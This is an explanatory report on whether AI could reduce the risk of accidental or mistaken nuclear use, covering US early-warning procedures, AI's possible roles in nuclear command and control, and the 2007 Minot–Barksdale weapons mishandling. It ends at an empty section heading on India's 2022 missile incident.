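# Could AI lower the risk of accidental nuclear use in peacetime and in a crisis?

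## How nuclear warning works and how it could lead to mistaken use

Nuclear early warning systems use satellites and radars to detect and assess missile launches, so that a leader has time to act before the warheads arrive. The United States and Russia have run such systems around the clock since the Cold War, and China is developing its own. These systems can also give false alarms of an attack, as Soviet satellites did in September 1983, and a leader might act on one. Analysts disagree about whether artificial intelligence would make such errors rarer or add new ones, and much of the disagreement depends on how a warning reaches a leader and who handles it on the way.

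Nuclear warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect attack and direct its nuclear forces. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the US system. They describe an "always/never" requirement that the system has to meet. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. These two requirements conflict because nearly everything that makes a launch quicker also removes an opportunity to stop it.

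### One warning, minute by minute

The United States has released far more about its procedures than other nuclear-armed states have, so the American process is the one outsiders can follow step by step. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes the sequence for a missile launched from Russia that takes about half an hour to arrive.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Sensor evidence so far |
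|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the hot plume of the rising missile and sends the data to warning teams | Infrared |
| 4 | The teams report their confidence in a threat to North America: none, medium or high | Infrared |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach | Infrared |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options | Infrared |
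| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and the teams confirm the attack | Infrared and radar |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates | Infrared, then both |
| 17–22 | The president orders a response and proves his or her identity by code; the Pentagon transmits the order; launch crews authenticate it | Both |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Both |
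| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate | |

The satellites can detect a missile's plume only while its engines burn, which takes four to seven minutes. Radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland then track the missile.

Officers do about three minutes of work between the first detection and the first phone call. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes that work from a 2011 Strategic Command manual, which Hayes's institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Newer rules may have replaced it. The manual divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means passing the result to the command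 centres.

Most of the reports the crews handle are of real missile launches. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, and combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. The crews' usual job is therefore to recognise that a real launch is part of someone else's test or war. Strategic Command acknowledged in the manual that the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted but not reduced to zero. More sensitive sensor settings produce more false alarms (warnings of attack when there is none), while less sensitive settings raise the chance of missing a real attack.

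The commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace command, judges whether North America is under attack. Officers reach that judgement through an escalating series of conference calls. In the early 1980s, according to a naval thesis that Hayes reproduces, routine missile conferences took place more than twice as often as in the late 1970s, and conferences to evaluate possible threats four times as often. These earlier stages screened out all but six events, which went on to the next stage, a threat assessment conference.

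The highest level of the warning process is an emergency conference with the president. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers would be among those who join. The advisers would describe and assess the possible attack, and the head of Strategic Command would explain the options. However, Blair wrote that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

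### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. The United States usually uses infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight reflecting off cloud might fool an infrared sensor, but it will not produce a radar echo on a ballistic path. For regional warning, Strategic Command also wants two satellites watching the same spot from different angles, which gives a better position fix. However, both satellites use infrared sensors, so they could make the same mistakes.

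Published accounts disagree on when a second sensor must confirm the threat. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's sequence, however, the president is on the phone, and may have heard the retaliatory options, before any radar has reported. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* instead presents the rule as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. That version fits Blair's timeline and is probably the safer reading. Under it, a president could spend several minutes hearing about an attack, including estimates of Russian civilian deaths, on infrared evidence alone.

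Dual phenomenology also has limits that more sensors would not remove. Satellites and radars fail in different ways, but their reports pass through shared command centres, where one fault could corrupt both. Together they can confirm that a missile is real, but not what it carries or why someone fired it.

### Launch under attack

The half-hour limit exists because the United States wants the option to launch under attack, which means firing missiles after warning of an attack but before the attacking warheads arrive. It could take longer to decide if it were willing to absorb the attack first. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, dates the posture to 1979, when American officials feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the command posts and the Minuteman missiles in their silos, leaving the country unable to retaliate. Planners later settled on a launch sequence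 of at least five minutes, which left about 25 minutes for detection, assessment and communication.

Estimates vary of how many of those minutes the president would have. Lewis estimates two to three at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*. Blair's schedule allows seven, from minute 10 to minute 17. But if the radars report as late as they might, only two of those seven minutes come after confirmation, so the two estimates may differ mainly in when they start counting.

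In Blair's timeline, the deadline comes from the missiles in silos, the only American weapons that have to launch before impact. Submarines begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and the bombers take hours. The president is also under pressure because an attack could cut off contact with the forces before any order gets out. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, discusses both pressures. It notes that a president can always decline to launch and keep gathering information, but it recommends keeping the option to launch promptly for its deterrent value. To relieve the pressure, it recommends forces and communications that can survive an attack, better-prepared advisers, and earlier recognition that an attack may be coming.

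Submarine-launched missiles can leave even less time to decide, because a submarine can fire from much closer to the American coast than a silo in Russia. The flight time depends on the submarine's distance and on how flat a path the missile takes, but the human steps do not get correspondingly shorter. On Blair's schedule, a warhead with a flight of less than 22 minutes lands before the first American silo missile has left, one with less than 17 minutes lands before the president's time to decide has run out, and one with less than ten may land before the first briefing is over. Blair judges that cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection entirely. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time. Faster software could save some seconds of processing in such an attack, but most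 of the minutes in the table go to people telephoning, briefing and authenticating.

### Accident, unauthorised use, mistaken use, escalation

Popular accounts often use "accidental nuclear war" to describe several different failures. Strictly, an accident is the unintended launch, detonation, loss or mishandling of a weapon through technical or human error. Unauthorised use is a launch or detonation by someone who lacks the authority to order it. Mistaken use occurs when the legitimate leader gives a valid order because of a false belief, most importantly the belief that an attack is under way, and the crews carry it out correctly. Every part of the system may work as designed. In deliberate escalation, the leader understands the situation well enough and chooses to use nuclear weapons anyway, perhaps to avoid losing a conventional war.

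AI could affect all of these in different ways. It might reduce accidents through better maintenance and tracking of weapons, and it might make unauthorised use harder or easier depending on whether defenders or intruders benefit more from it. Some errors fall between categories. Blair recalled an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one, a failure of message handling rather than sensors. Warning software most directly affects the risk of mistaken use, which it could raise or lower. It can influence deliberate escalation indirectly, by changing what a leader believes about the enemy's intentions or the available options, but that choice does not rest on a false alarm that a better detector could have caught.

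According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, most analysts now consider miscalculation or escalation during a crisis or a conventional war a greater risk than the surprise attack that the nuclear posture was built around. Better detection would not prevent all such miscalculation. A leader might read every sensor correctly and still use nuclear weapons by mistake, after wrongly concluding that a strike on a radar, or on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, is the start of a nuclear attack. Saltini and colleagues call this the entanglement problem, and many American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems have it because they support both kinds of mission.

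### What changes between calm and crisis

The conditions in which a warning arrives matter as much as its content. In peacetime, forces are on routine alert. In a period of heightened warning, there is a crisis, forces are readier, and an attack seems possible. In an exchange, nuclear weapons are already in use on a large scale. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion with two former US officials, host Jordan Schneider suggested that the best case for AI might lie in the first two conditions. During an exchange, leaders already know they are at war, and the sensors and communication links may have been destroyed.

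A missile from Russia takes half an hour to arrive both in peacetime and in a crisis, but people treat an ambiguous signal differently. In peacetime, an officer has every reason to think that a lone alarm is a fault, because attacks essentially never happen. In a crisis, the same alarm fits what everyone already fears. Forces on both sides are also more ready to fire, so there are fewer steps between an error and an irreversible act. The other side's preparations also produce real signs of danger, which make a false one harder to recognize.

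Missile warnings can also get less checking in a crisis. Strategic Command's manual describes a second kind of warning, for troops and allies abroad who face short-range missiles. Because these missiles have very short flight times, commanders there accept more false reports in return for speed. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis or a war the site commander may reduce this to one. The change does not apply to the assessment of an attack on North America, but the two kinds of warning share satellites and ground stations. Hayes worries, based on his impression from reading the procedures, that a regional error could now spread through a centralised system in seconds, whereas the looser Cold War network of commands might have contained it. There are no current public figures on how many events the system detects and dismisses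 each day, so outsiders cannot judge how well it contains errors.

One advantage of a crisis is that it can give officials advance notice. Chambers and colleagues argue that if intelligence staff recognise the signs of a coming attack hours or days ahead, officials can prepare options before the first missile warning arrives and have more time to deliberate when it does. They could use that time either to question the warning or to get ready to launch.

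### Five functions and three kinds of software

The damage a piece of software can do depends heavily on where it sits within NC3. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff, assesses the risk in each of the usual five NC3 functions in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

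- **Situation monitoring** runs from missile warning to the assessment of general political developments. Long thinks AI could help by combining sensor data with records of past launches and with intelligence on the enemy's readiness. He expects the added risk of a false alarm to be modest compared with that of the semi-automated system already in place.
- **Decision-making** covers the consultation that leads to an order. Here Long describes a slope. At the top is the president's binder of options, shown on a tablet instead of paper. Further down come a searchable version, one that guesses what the president wants to know, and one that recommends a course of action. He thinks each step probably adds risk.
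- **Planning** means drawing up options for the use of forces. Long places it towards the safer end, and notes that machine learning already helps analysts sort the satellite images behind much American targeting.
- **Force management** is logistics, maintenance, training and readiness. He sees the clearest benefit at the lowest risk here, and suggests that AI might help prevent errors like those the US Air Force made in handling nuclear weapons in 2007.
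- **Force direction** is the sending of orders to use weapons or to stop. Finding a working route for a message through a damaged network is fairly safe, in Long's view. Letting software redesign an attack as it unfolds is not.

These are one expert's judgements, and he gives no measurements to support them. Opponents of AI in warning have most reason to contest Long's claim about false alarms, because it compares an existing system with a hypothetical one.

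The term "AI" covers at least three kinds of software, which fail in different ways. The oldest follows fixed rules that a programmer writes in advance, such as issuing an alert if a heat source passes a certain brightness or a track fits a ballistic path. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that missile warning relies on this type of software and that human operators validate its reports. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace how the software produced it. This type is weakest in situations the programmer did not foresee.

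Engineers build a trained classifier by giving a program many labelled examples, such as rocket plumes, fires and glare, instead of writing rules to tell them apart. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match the engineers' labels. A classifier can pick out patterns too messy for rules, but how it reaches a label is hard to inspect, and it may fail on inputs unlike its examples. This is a problem for nuclear warning because crews have recorded many test and battlefield launches but have never recorded a large nuclear attack.

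A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It would be of little use for detecting a missile's exhaust plume in infrared data. It could summarise intelligence reports for a commander or answer a president's question in plain words, which puts it on Long's slope of decision aids. It can also state falsehoods fluently, and it may give different answers when asked the same question twice.

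### How much AI is already in NC3

Whether AI is already in NC3 depends largely on what counts as AI. If fixed rules qualify, it has been there for decades, as Mishra and Reiner say. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable for which Long wrote his essay also took it as given that AI is in some components. There is less public evidence for trained software. One example is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. The public case that language models are used in nuclear warning rests on inference. Saltini and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is under way, and point to the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let US nuclear weapons laboratories test their models. But those laboratories do research, so testing a model at Los Alamos is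 weak evidence that NORAD uses one for warning. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI in a Navy data link, though they acknowledge that its maker does not mention it.

Official statements describe plans more than deployed systems. In its 2025 posture statement, US Strategic Command wrote that it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", subordinate to human authority, and that it needed data scientists to do so. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had not mentioned AI. Yet in June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who analyse military AI, told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some of them, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. These accounts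 are compatible, since nuclear AI can be both a stated aim and a low priority.

Outsiders know even less about other states. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that how each country's military is integrating AI is "obviously a well-kept secret". The Chinese–American statement of November 2024 on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not warning software. Russia's best-known automated system, Perimetr, dates from the Soviet era. Long describes it as a semi-automated system that would enable a launch without further action by the leadership, once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met. It was built for a war in which the leaders might already be dead, and outsiders can infer little from it about how Russia processes warning data today.

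China may be the most important unknown. The US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China is developing the ability to detect incoming missiles and fire back before they land, which would expose it to the kind of false alarm that the United States and the Soviet Union experienced. Saltini and colleagues observe that China can install current technology faster because it has no Cold War hardware to retrofit. India and Pakistan concentrate their command hubs near their political centres and have less infrastructure supporting them, so a single failure could matter more there than in the large, dispersed American system.

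## The case that AI would make false warnings rarer

American warning crews mostly report real missile launches, but to find them they have to sort through many more false tracks. A track is a series of sensor detections that software has joined into the path of one supposed object. Space Systems Command, which develops satellites and ground systems for the US Space Force, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only about five real events a month, but Hayes cites at least six missiles in a single uneventful shift, so the command may be counting different things. It also uses "false alarm" loosely, since crews dismiss almost all of these tracks at the first stage and leaders never hear of them.

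Supporters of AI in early warning argue that better software could discard more false tracks and help crews judge the rest more accurately, so fewer errors would reach the conference calls in which officers assess a threat. Space Systems Command expects new satellites and geopolitical changes to produce more tracks, both real and false, which would add to crews' workload. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that a program feels no fear or anger, so in a crisis it might give leaders a steadier reading of the data than a frightened analyst would. He also warns that it can pick up biases from the people who train it.

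### Four mechanisms

Supporters have proposed at least four ways for AI to remove errors from warning.

| Mechanism | Inputs | Output | Error it should remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Satellite, radar and intelligence reports | One assessment of the event, with a level of confidence | Trusting a single misleading source |
| Signature matching | The event's heat signature or track, and records of past launches | How closely the event resembles a known missile | Mistaking glare, a fire or a routine test for an attack |
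| Fault detection | The sensors' own readings over time | A flag on any sensor that behaves abnormally | Mistaking broken equipment for an attack |
| Multi-model voting | The verdicts of several different models | A combined verdict | Passing on one model's mistake as a warning |

**Data fusion** extends the logic of dual phenomenology to more sources. The software would match reports by time and position to identify which ones describe the same object, combine them into one estimate of the chance of a launch, and revise it as more data arrived. Suppose a satellite detects a bright spot over a Russian missile field. If a second satellite with a view of the same field detects nothing, the estimate should fall. It should fall further if radars find nothing where the missile ought to be a few minutes later. Officers already reason this way, but software could do it faster and with more sources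 than a crew can follow at once.

Some of those sources could provide evidence of an adversary's intent, which satellites and radars cannot measure. In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Long proposes adding intelligence on an adversary's readiness and patrol patterns. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest analysing whom foreign leaders talk to. One expert they interviewed said that Russian nuclear decisions became much harder to understand during the pandemic because Vladimir Putin was not talking to anyone.

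In peacetime, intelligence of this kind would nearly always suggest that an alarm was false, because the rival's forces would be at routine readiness. In a crisis, it could make a false alarm more convincing. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a state that expects to be struck and is preparing to launch under attack might look much like one preparing to strike first.

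**Signature matching**, as described in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. A close match with a missile that its owner often tests would help a crew recognise another test. A signature unlike that of any known missile would suggest glare or a fire, but it could also come from a missile that nobody has recorded before. Rautenbach notes that extensive launch records exist for older ballistic missiles, but that engineers may have to simulate newer ones.

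Horowitz and colleagues compare this method to antivirus software, which searches for the signatures of known malicious programs. They add that newer machine-learning methods can detect unusual activity even without a known signature. However, an analyst can conclude from such a result only that something is unusual.

**Fault detection** looks for unusual patterns in the warning system itself. Engineers would train a model on a sensor's normal readings to flag departures from them, such as a detector suddenly reporting dozens of events while its neighbours report none. Agahi argues that this would be especially useful because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. The model could also be trained without examples of an attack, using only records of normal operation, which every working sensor produces all day. But a strange reading can have a real cause, so the safe response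 to a flag is to check the sensor, not to ignore its readings.

**Multi-model voting** guards against the AI's own errors. Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", in which a warning system combines the outputs of several distinct models so that one model's bias or fabrication can't produce a false warning on its own. They don't specify the voting rule, which would affect the result.

Suppose three models each misread a harmless event as an attack with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Under majority voting, a false warning requires at least two of them to be wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. If *p* is 1 per cent, the result is about 0.03 per cent, less than a thirtieth of the rate for one model. Requiring all three to agree would cut the figure to one in a million, but an error by any one model could then block the warning of a real attack. The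 calculation also depends heavily on independence, and models that share training data or a faulty satellite will tend to be wrong together.

### How far the experts go

Long makes the boldest claim for AI in warning, that the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing system. He gives two reasons. First, the processing of American infrared and radar data is already highly automated, so AI would take over work from older software more than from unaided human judgement. Second, AI is good at combining varied inputs quickly when there is plenty of historical data, which observations of past missile launches provide.

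These grounds make the claim plausible but do not establish it. Computers already do much of the work, so automation in warning is nothing new, but a trained model might still fail more often than fixed rules that engineers have spent decades correcting. His comparison also doesn't specify how a state would install the AI. If the AI replaced the present assessment and had a lower false-alarm rate, the total risk would fall. If it ran alongside the present system and could raise its own alarms, it would add at least a modest risk, unless it also helped crews dismiss some of the old system's alarms.

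Others at the roundtable for which Long wrote were more cautious. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, using AI to integrate data from early-warning sites may worsen the risk of accidental error. Participants saw an opportunity to reduce risk in wider intelligence and surveillance work, where AI could improve the processing and analysis of data. The publication contains both Long's case for fusion and this warning against it, but no measurements for either.

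The broadest evidence of expert support comes from Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 senior specialists in nuclear security and technology about the risks and opportunities of AI and other commercial technologies. Greater confidence in warning was one of the three opportunities the interviewees raised most often. Those who raised it expected more sensors and better data fusion to reduce false warnings, lower uncertainty in a crisis and create more chances to de-escalate. Shaw and colleagues stress that they are describing a range of answers, not a consensus, and do not report how many of the 32 held this view. Several interviewees also feared that an adversary could use the same technologies to corrupt the information that reaches a president. The interviews are good evidence that informed people take the idea seriously, but they do not measure how large the benefit would be.

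Nobody has ever launched a large nuclear attack, so Shaw and colleagues conclude that developers would need synthetic data to achieve the benefits they describe. Synthetic data are artificial records that algorithms generate to simulate events that have not happened. One interviewee urged great care in developing, validating and applying such data to a task as consequential as nuclear warning. A simulated attack contains its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack, so a model that performs very well on simulated attacks could still perform badly in a real one. Shaw and colleagues suggest agreeing on standards and safeguards for synthetic data as a first step, and think these might later serve as a basis for risk-reduction talks between nuclear rivals.

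Horowitz and colleagues gave a more limited endorsement. They wrote that more advanced automation in early warning could reduce the risk of false alarms by improving operators' awareness of what is happening, and could help them separate threats from false cues as the volume of data grows. They noted that automation had improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants. But they called many of the possible gains in nuclear command speculative, and by automation they mostly meant software that follows fixed rules. They considered machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control. They expected most nuclear-armed states to avoid automating early warning much further, except to have people and machines work more closely together to catch false alarms.

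Machine learning has improved enormously since they assessed it in 2019, but their point about data is much less dated. They observed that there are no data on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack, and a more capable model would not change that. This lack of data also weakens the comparison with airliners, because airlines make millions of similar flights and engineers can learn from each failure.

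### What the Pentagon has sought

The most relevant American programme is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. In January 2024 C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, reported that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing this software for the Space Force. The company aimed to deliver it in early 2025 for the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of American missile-warning satellites. According to Agahi, the software uses information such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. It is therefore a trained classifier that works on tracks, and a form of signature matching.

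The developers' results are impressive if they hold up in use. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that the algorithms cut false tracks from the system's high-orbit satellites by 80%. If the ratio of 1,200 false alarms per real launch is accurate, about 240 would remain, and crews could give each one far more attention.

But the headline figure measures only how many false tracks the software removes. A filter that deleted four out of every five tracks at random would also remove 80 per cent of the false ones, along with 80 per cent of the real missiles. Judging the software therefore also requires the share of real launches that it wrongly discards. Crews can already reduce either false alarms or missed launches by adjusting sensor sensitivity, but doing so increases the other error. A good classifier would be valuable because it could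 reduce one without increasing the other.

An 80 per cent cut in false tracks also does not mean an 80 per cent cut in the risk of mistaken nuclear use, because crews were already dismissing nearly all of these tracks. The dangerous ones are the few convincing enough to pass several stages of checking, and the overall figure does not show whether the software removes those too.

It is unclear whether the software went into service. Reim reported a plan to integrate it into the ground stations and begin operational use in 2025. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page lists it by name, but that does not show whether the Space Force adopted it. In 2026, Agahi still treated its success as a possibility. Space Systems Command also describes a team that won an innovation competition with a proposal to use machine learning to deal with the growing number of tracks by 2026. That may be the same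 software or a parallel effort.

A newer project is closer to data fusion. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has requested proposals for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with responses due on 24 September 2026. The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds with classified intelligence reports to produce a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It would display this picture to operators and feed the data directly to automated command systems. Each alert would carry a confidence score, and the unit wants to be able to trace the reasoning and data behind the results. The software would have to show results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

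This is good evidence that the Pentagon wants AI to fuse missile data, but much weaker evidence that it expects fewer nuclear false alarms. The unit's description mentions neither nuclear warning nor false alarms. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026; also carried by Defense News on 11 September) discusses the project in the context of wartime missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors.

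The unit's priorities also differ from those of people who want AI mainly as a check on error. It requires bidders to meet the five-second limit, but lists a record of improved accuracy over existing systems and proven validation against realistic test cases only as features that would distinguish one bid from another. It also wants alerts that can support fully automated workflows as well as human analysts. A system that met these requirements might reduce false alarms, but a bidder could meet the mandatory ones without showing that its system does so.

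### Why the gain would come before an exchange

The case for AI in warning is strongest in peacetime, weaker in a crisis and very weak once nuclear weapons are being used on a large scale. Jordan Schneider suggested something similar on ChinaTalk. Long, Rautenbach, and Shaw and colleagues do not make these distinctions, but they follow from what these writers say about data.

A model can learn what false alarms look like from peacetime data, because it mainly needs examples of events that are not attacks. These occur constantly and include test launches, regional wars, glare and failing sensors. Crews can label each event once they know what it was. The claim that AI could reduce false alarms is therefore much better supported than a claim that it could recognise a nuclear attack, for which developers have only simulations.

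In peacetime, people also have time to find and correct mistakes. An officer has little reason to act before the radar results arrive. If the radars detect nothing, the officer can dismiss the alarm, and engineers can study the error, correct the label and retrain the model before the next false alarm. The Defense Innovation Unit's request provides for this work. It requires several years of data to be stored for analysis after an event, and it favours bidders who can monitor and retrain their models in service.

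Only some of these advantages remain in a crisis. The sensors still work and the records are still useful, but rival forces may be behaving in ways that the peacetime data do not cover. Officers may also be less willing to wait, and they might not have time to study a serious error. Supporters can still argue that a good filter would be most useful in a crisis, because that is when officers are most likely to believe a false alarm. That is reasonable, but it depends on the filter having first worked well on routine events.

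All four mechanisms would deteriorate together during a large exchange. Fusion would lose its inputs as sensors and communication links failed. Signature matching would have to process large numbers of missiles arriving at once, and the launch records contain nothing similar. A fault detector would flag sensors everywhere, many with faults caused by the attack. Voting would help little because the models, having learned from peacetime events, would all be operating in unfamiliar conditions.

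The line between peacetime and crisis is not always clear. A surprise attack would begin while the software was still working in peacetime conditions, and a model trained to filter out harmless events might filter out the attack too. How much this matters depends on the state. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country confident it could retaliate after a first strike can better tolerate missing an attack, which should make it less inclined to rely too heavily on automation.

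By their account, Chinese officials have the opposite concern and worry more about failing to detect a disarming strike than about a false alarm. China has invested in AI decision support partly to avoid such a failure. A better classifier can give a state fewer false alarms, fewer missed attacks or some of each, depending on where its engineers set the warning threshold. The United States might use the improvement to make false warnings rarer, but a state that feared losing its forces in a first strike could use it to catch more possible attacks, and its leaders might hear no fewer false warnings than before.

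## The case for using AI only in upkeep, custody checks and crisis communication

Some specialists would use AI first in the routine work around nuclear weapons and keep it away from launch decisions. They argue that it could make accidents rarer at little risk in tasks where errors take effect slowly and can be seen and reversed. If software wrongly predicts that a cooling pump will fail, a technician inspects a healthy pump, whereas a president may have only a few minutes to find the mistake in a false report of an attack.

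The closest thing to a collective statement of this view comes from two roundtables in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes the first, a meeting of 30 specialists in February 2025. They broadly agreed that AI carried little risk in maintenance and force management and could improve both. Speakers worried less about AI output that a person can check without time pressure than about output meant to support a rapid decision.

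Long wrote his essay for the second roundtable, which more than 60 people attended in February 2026. Participants saw less risk in using AI for research, such as simulating how warheads age, than for decision support, where they thought the risk could be extreme. The Federation of American Scientists then listed uses to try first, including maintenance, logistics, finding cyber weaknesses, detecting anomalies, sorting satellite images and helping to verify agreements. It offered the list for discussion and did not claim that any participant endorsed it. The list rests more on expert judgement than on measurements of how AI performs in nuclear upkeep.

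### How each task could prevent an accident

Predictive maintenance extends fault detection from sensors to other equipment. A model trained on past breakdowns can flag a machine whose readings, such as temperature or vibration, suggest that it is about to fail. Technicians can then replace a part in a launcher or a warning computer before it fails. Long estimates that the risk is low partly because military logistics resembles civilian work that already uses AI. That comparison is stronger for trucks and generators than for warheads, which are few and seldom fail, so there are few breakdowns to learn from. The model's errors stay harmless only while commanders keep up regular inspections. If they cut inspections because the model has flagged no problems, a fault it misses could go unnoticed for years.

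Custody software would compare where each weapon or component should be with where staff last recorded it. In 2006, the US Air Force mistakenly shipped parts of intercontinental missiles to Taiwan. The Pentagon's Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management cited that shipment as one of two serious incidents that exposed the service's mishandling of nuclear materiel. An ordinary database can flag a part that is missing from its shelf. AI might help where the records are messy, for example if two depots describe the same part differently. If the AI flagged a mismatch by mistake, staff would have to do a recount.

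Long also suggests that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could keep cryptographic keys and software up to date. Crews use these keys to confirm that a message is genuine, so a unit with an outdated key might be unable to confirm a real order, including an order to stop. An agent could compare each unit's keys and software with the current list and report any that were out of date. Letting it install the updates would be riskier, because one bad update could disable many units at once. Long does not distinguish between reporting and installing, but the distinction seems necessary if the case for using AI depends on its errors being reversible.

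In cyber defence, a model would search code for flaws that an intruder could use to corrupt a warning or forge a message, and programmers would fix them before the code went into service. If the model reported a flaw that did not exist, the programmers would lose some time checking. However, intruders can run the same kind of search, and the 2025 participants expected AI to make hacking more efficient. Part of the benefit would therefore be keeping up with attackers.

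The federation's 2025 recommendations included comparing AI with simpler technical or organisational changes before adopting it. Two peacetime accidents make that comparison possible.

### From Minot to Barksdale, 2007

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles about 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew believed the missiles carried no warheads. According to UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008), Senator Carl Levin said that for more than 36 hours nobody knew where the missiles were or even noticed they were missing.

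The fullest public account is the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The Air Force was removing the warheads from missiles at Minot and then flying the missiles to Barksdale. Each plane carried six missiles under each wing, on a mount called a pylon. Minot staff had scheduled two pylons, but later replaced one with a pylon whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the document that crews used for their daily work, so the crews collected a pylon whose missiles still had their warheads.

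The crew that opened the storage facility should have checked the payload of every missile before doing anything else, and the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should then have checked again. None of the four groups did so properly. At Barksdale, another convoy crew followed the procedure and found the warheads, so the existing check worked the first time anyone carried it out properly.

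The board found that the lapse at Minot had a long history. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had started to hook up the trailer before the check was finished. They had once marked unarmed pylons with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. Some staff did not think "verify" meant physically looking. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover by serial number for bomber weapons, though it still required one for land-based missile warheads.

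| What failed | Simpler remedy | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| The crews' work document did not match the movement plan | A program that compares the two lists | Help in comparing plans written in ordinary prose |
| Four groups did not check the payload | A barcode scan that must succeed before the gate opens | Cameras that recognise a skipped check |
| Armed and unarmed missiles looked alike and shared a building | Separate storage | Very little |
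| Crews cut corners for years and inspectors missed it | Inspections that cover the whole procedure | Detection of gradual changes in how crews work |

A barcode scanner would probably have stopped the transfer, but only if it had used the right record. The outdated work document still listed the armed pylon, so a scan against it would have cleared the load. A scan against the build-up sheet, which recorded each pylon's warheads by serial number, would have revealed the mistake, as would a scan against the movement plan. Crews who skip a visual check can also skip a scan, so the scanner would have to control the gate.

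AI might have contributed most by detecting the slow decline in how closely crews followed the rules. A nuclear readiness inspection sometimes involved as few as one aircraft, and inspectors did not notice how far practice had moved from the rules. If Minot had logged the time of each step, software might have flagged crews who started a step early, although a simple chart of those times would have shown the same thing to anyone who looked at it.

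Predictive maintenance could have made this kind of accident more likely. The change of plan at Minot began with the expiry dates of missile parts, and software that rescheduled maintenance more often would create more changes for crews to overlook. Long plausibly suggests that AI might prevent errors like those of 2007, but most of the benefit was available without AI. The board's main procedural remedies were approval by the wing commander, signed handovers, separate storage and fuller inspections.

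### The missile India fired into Pakistan, 2022

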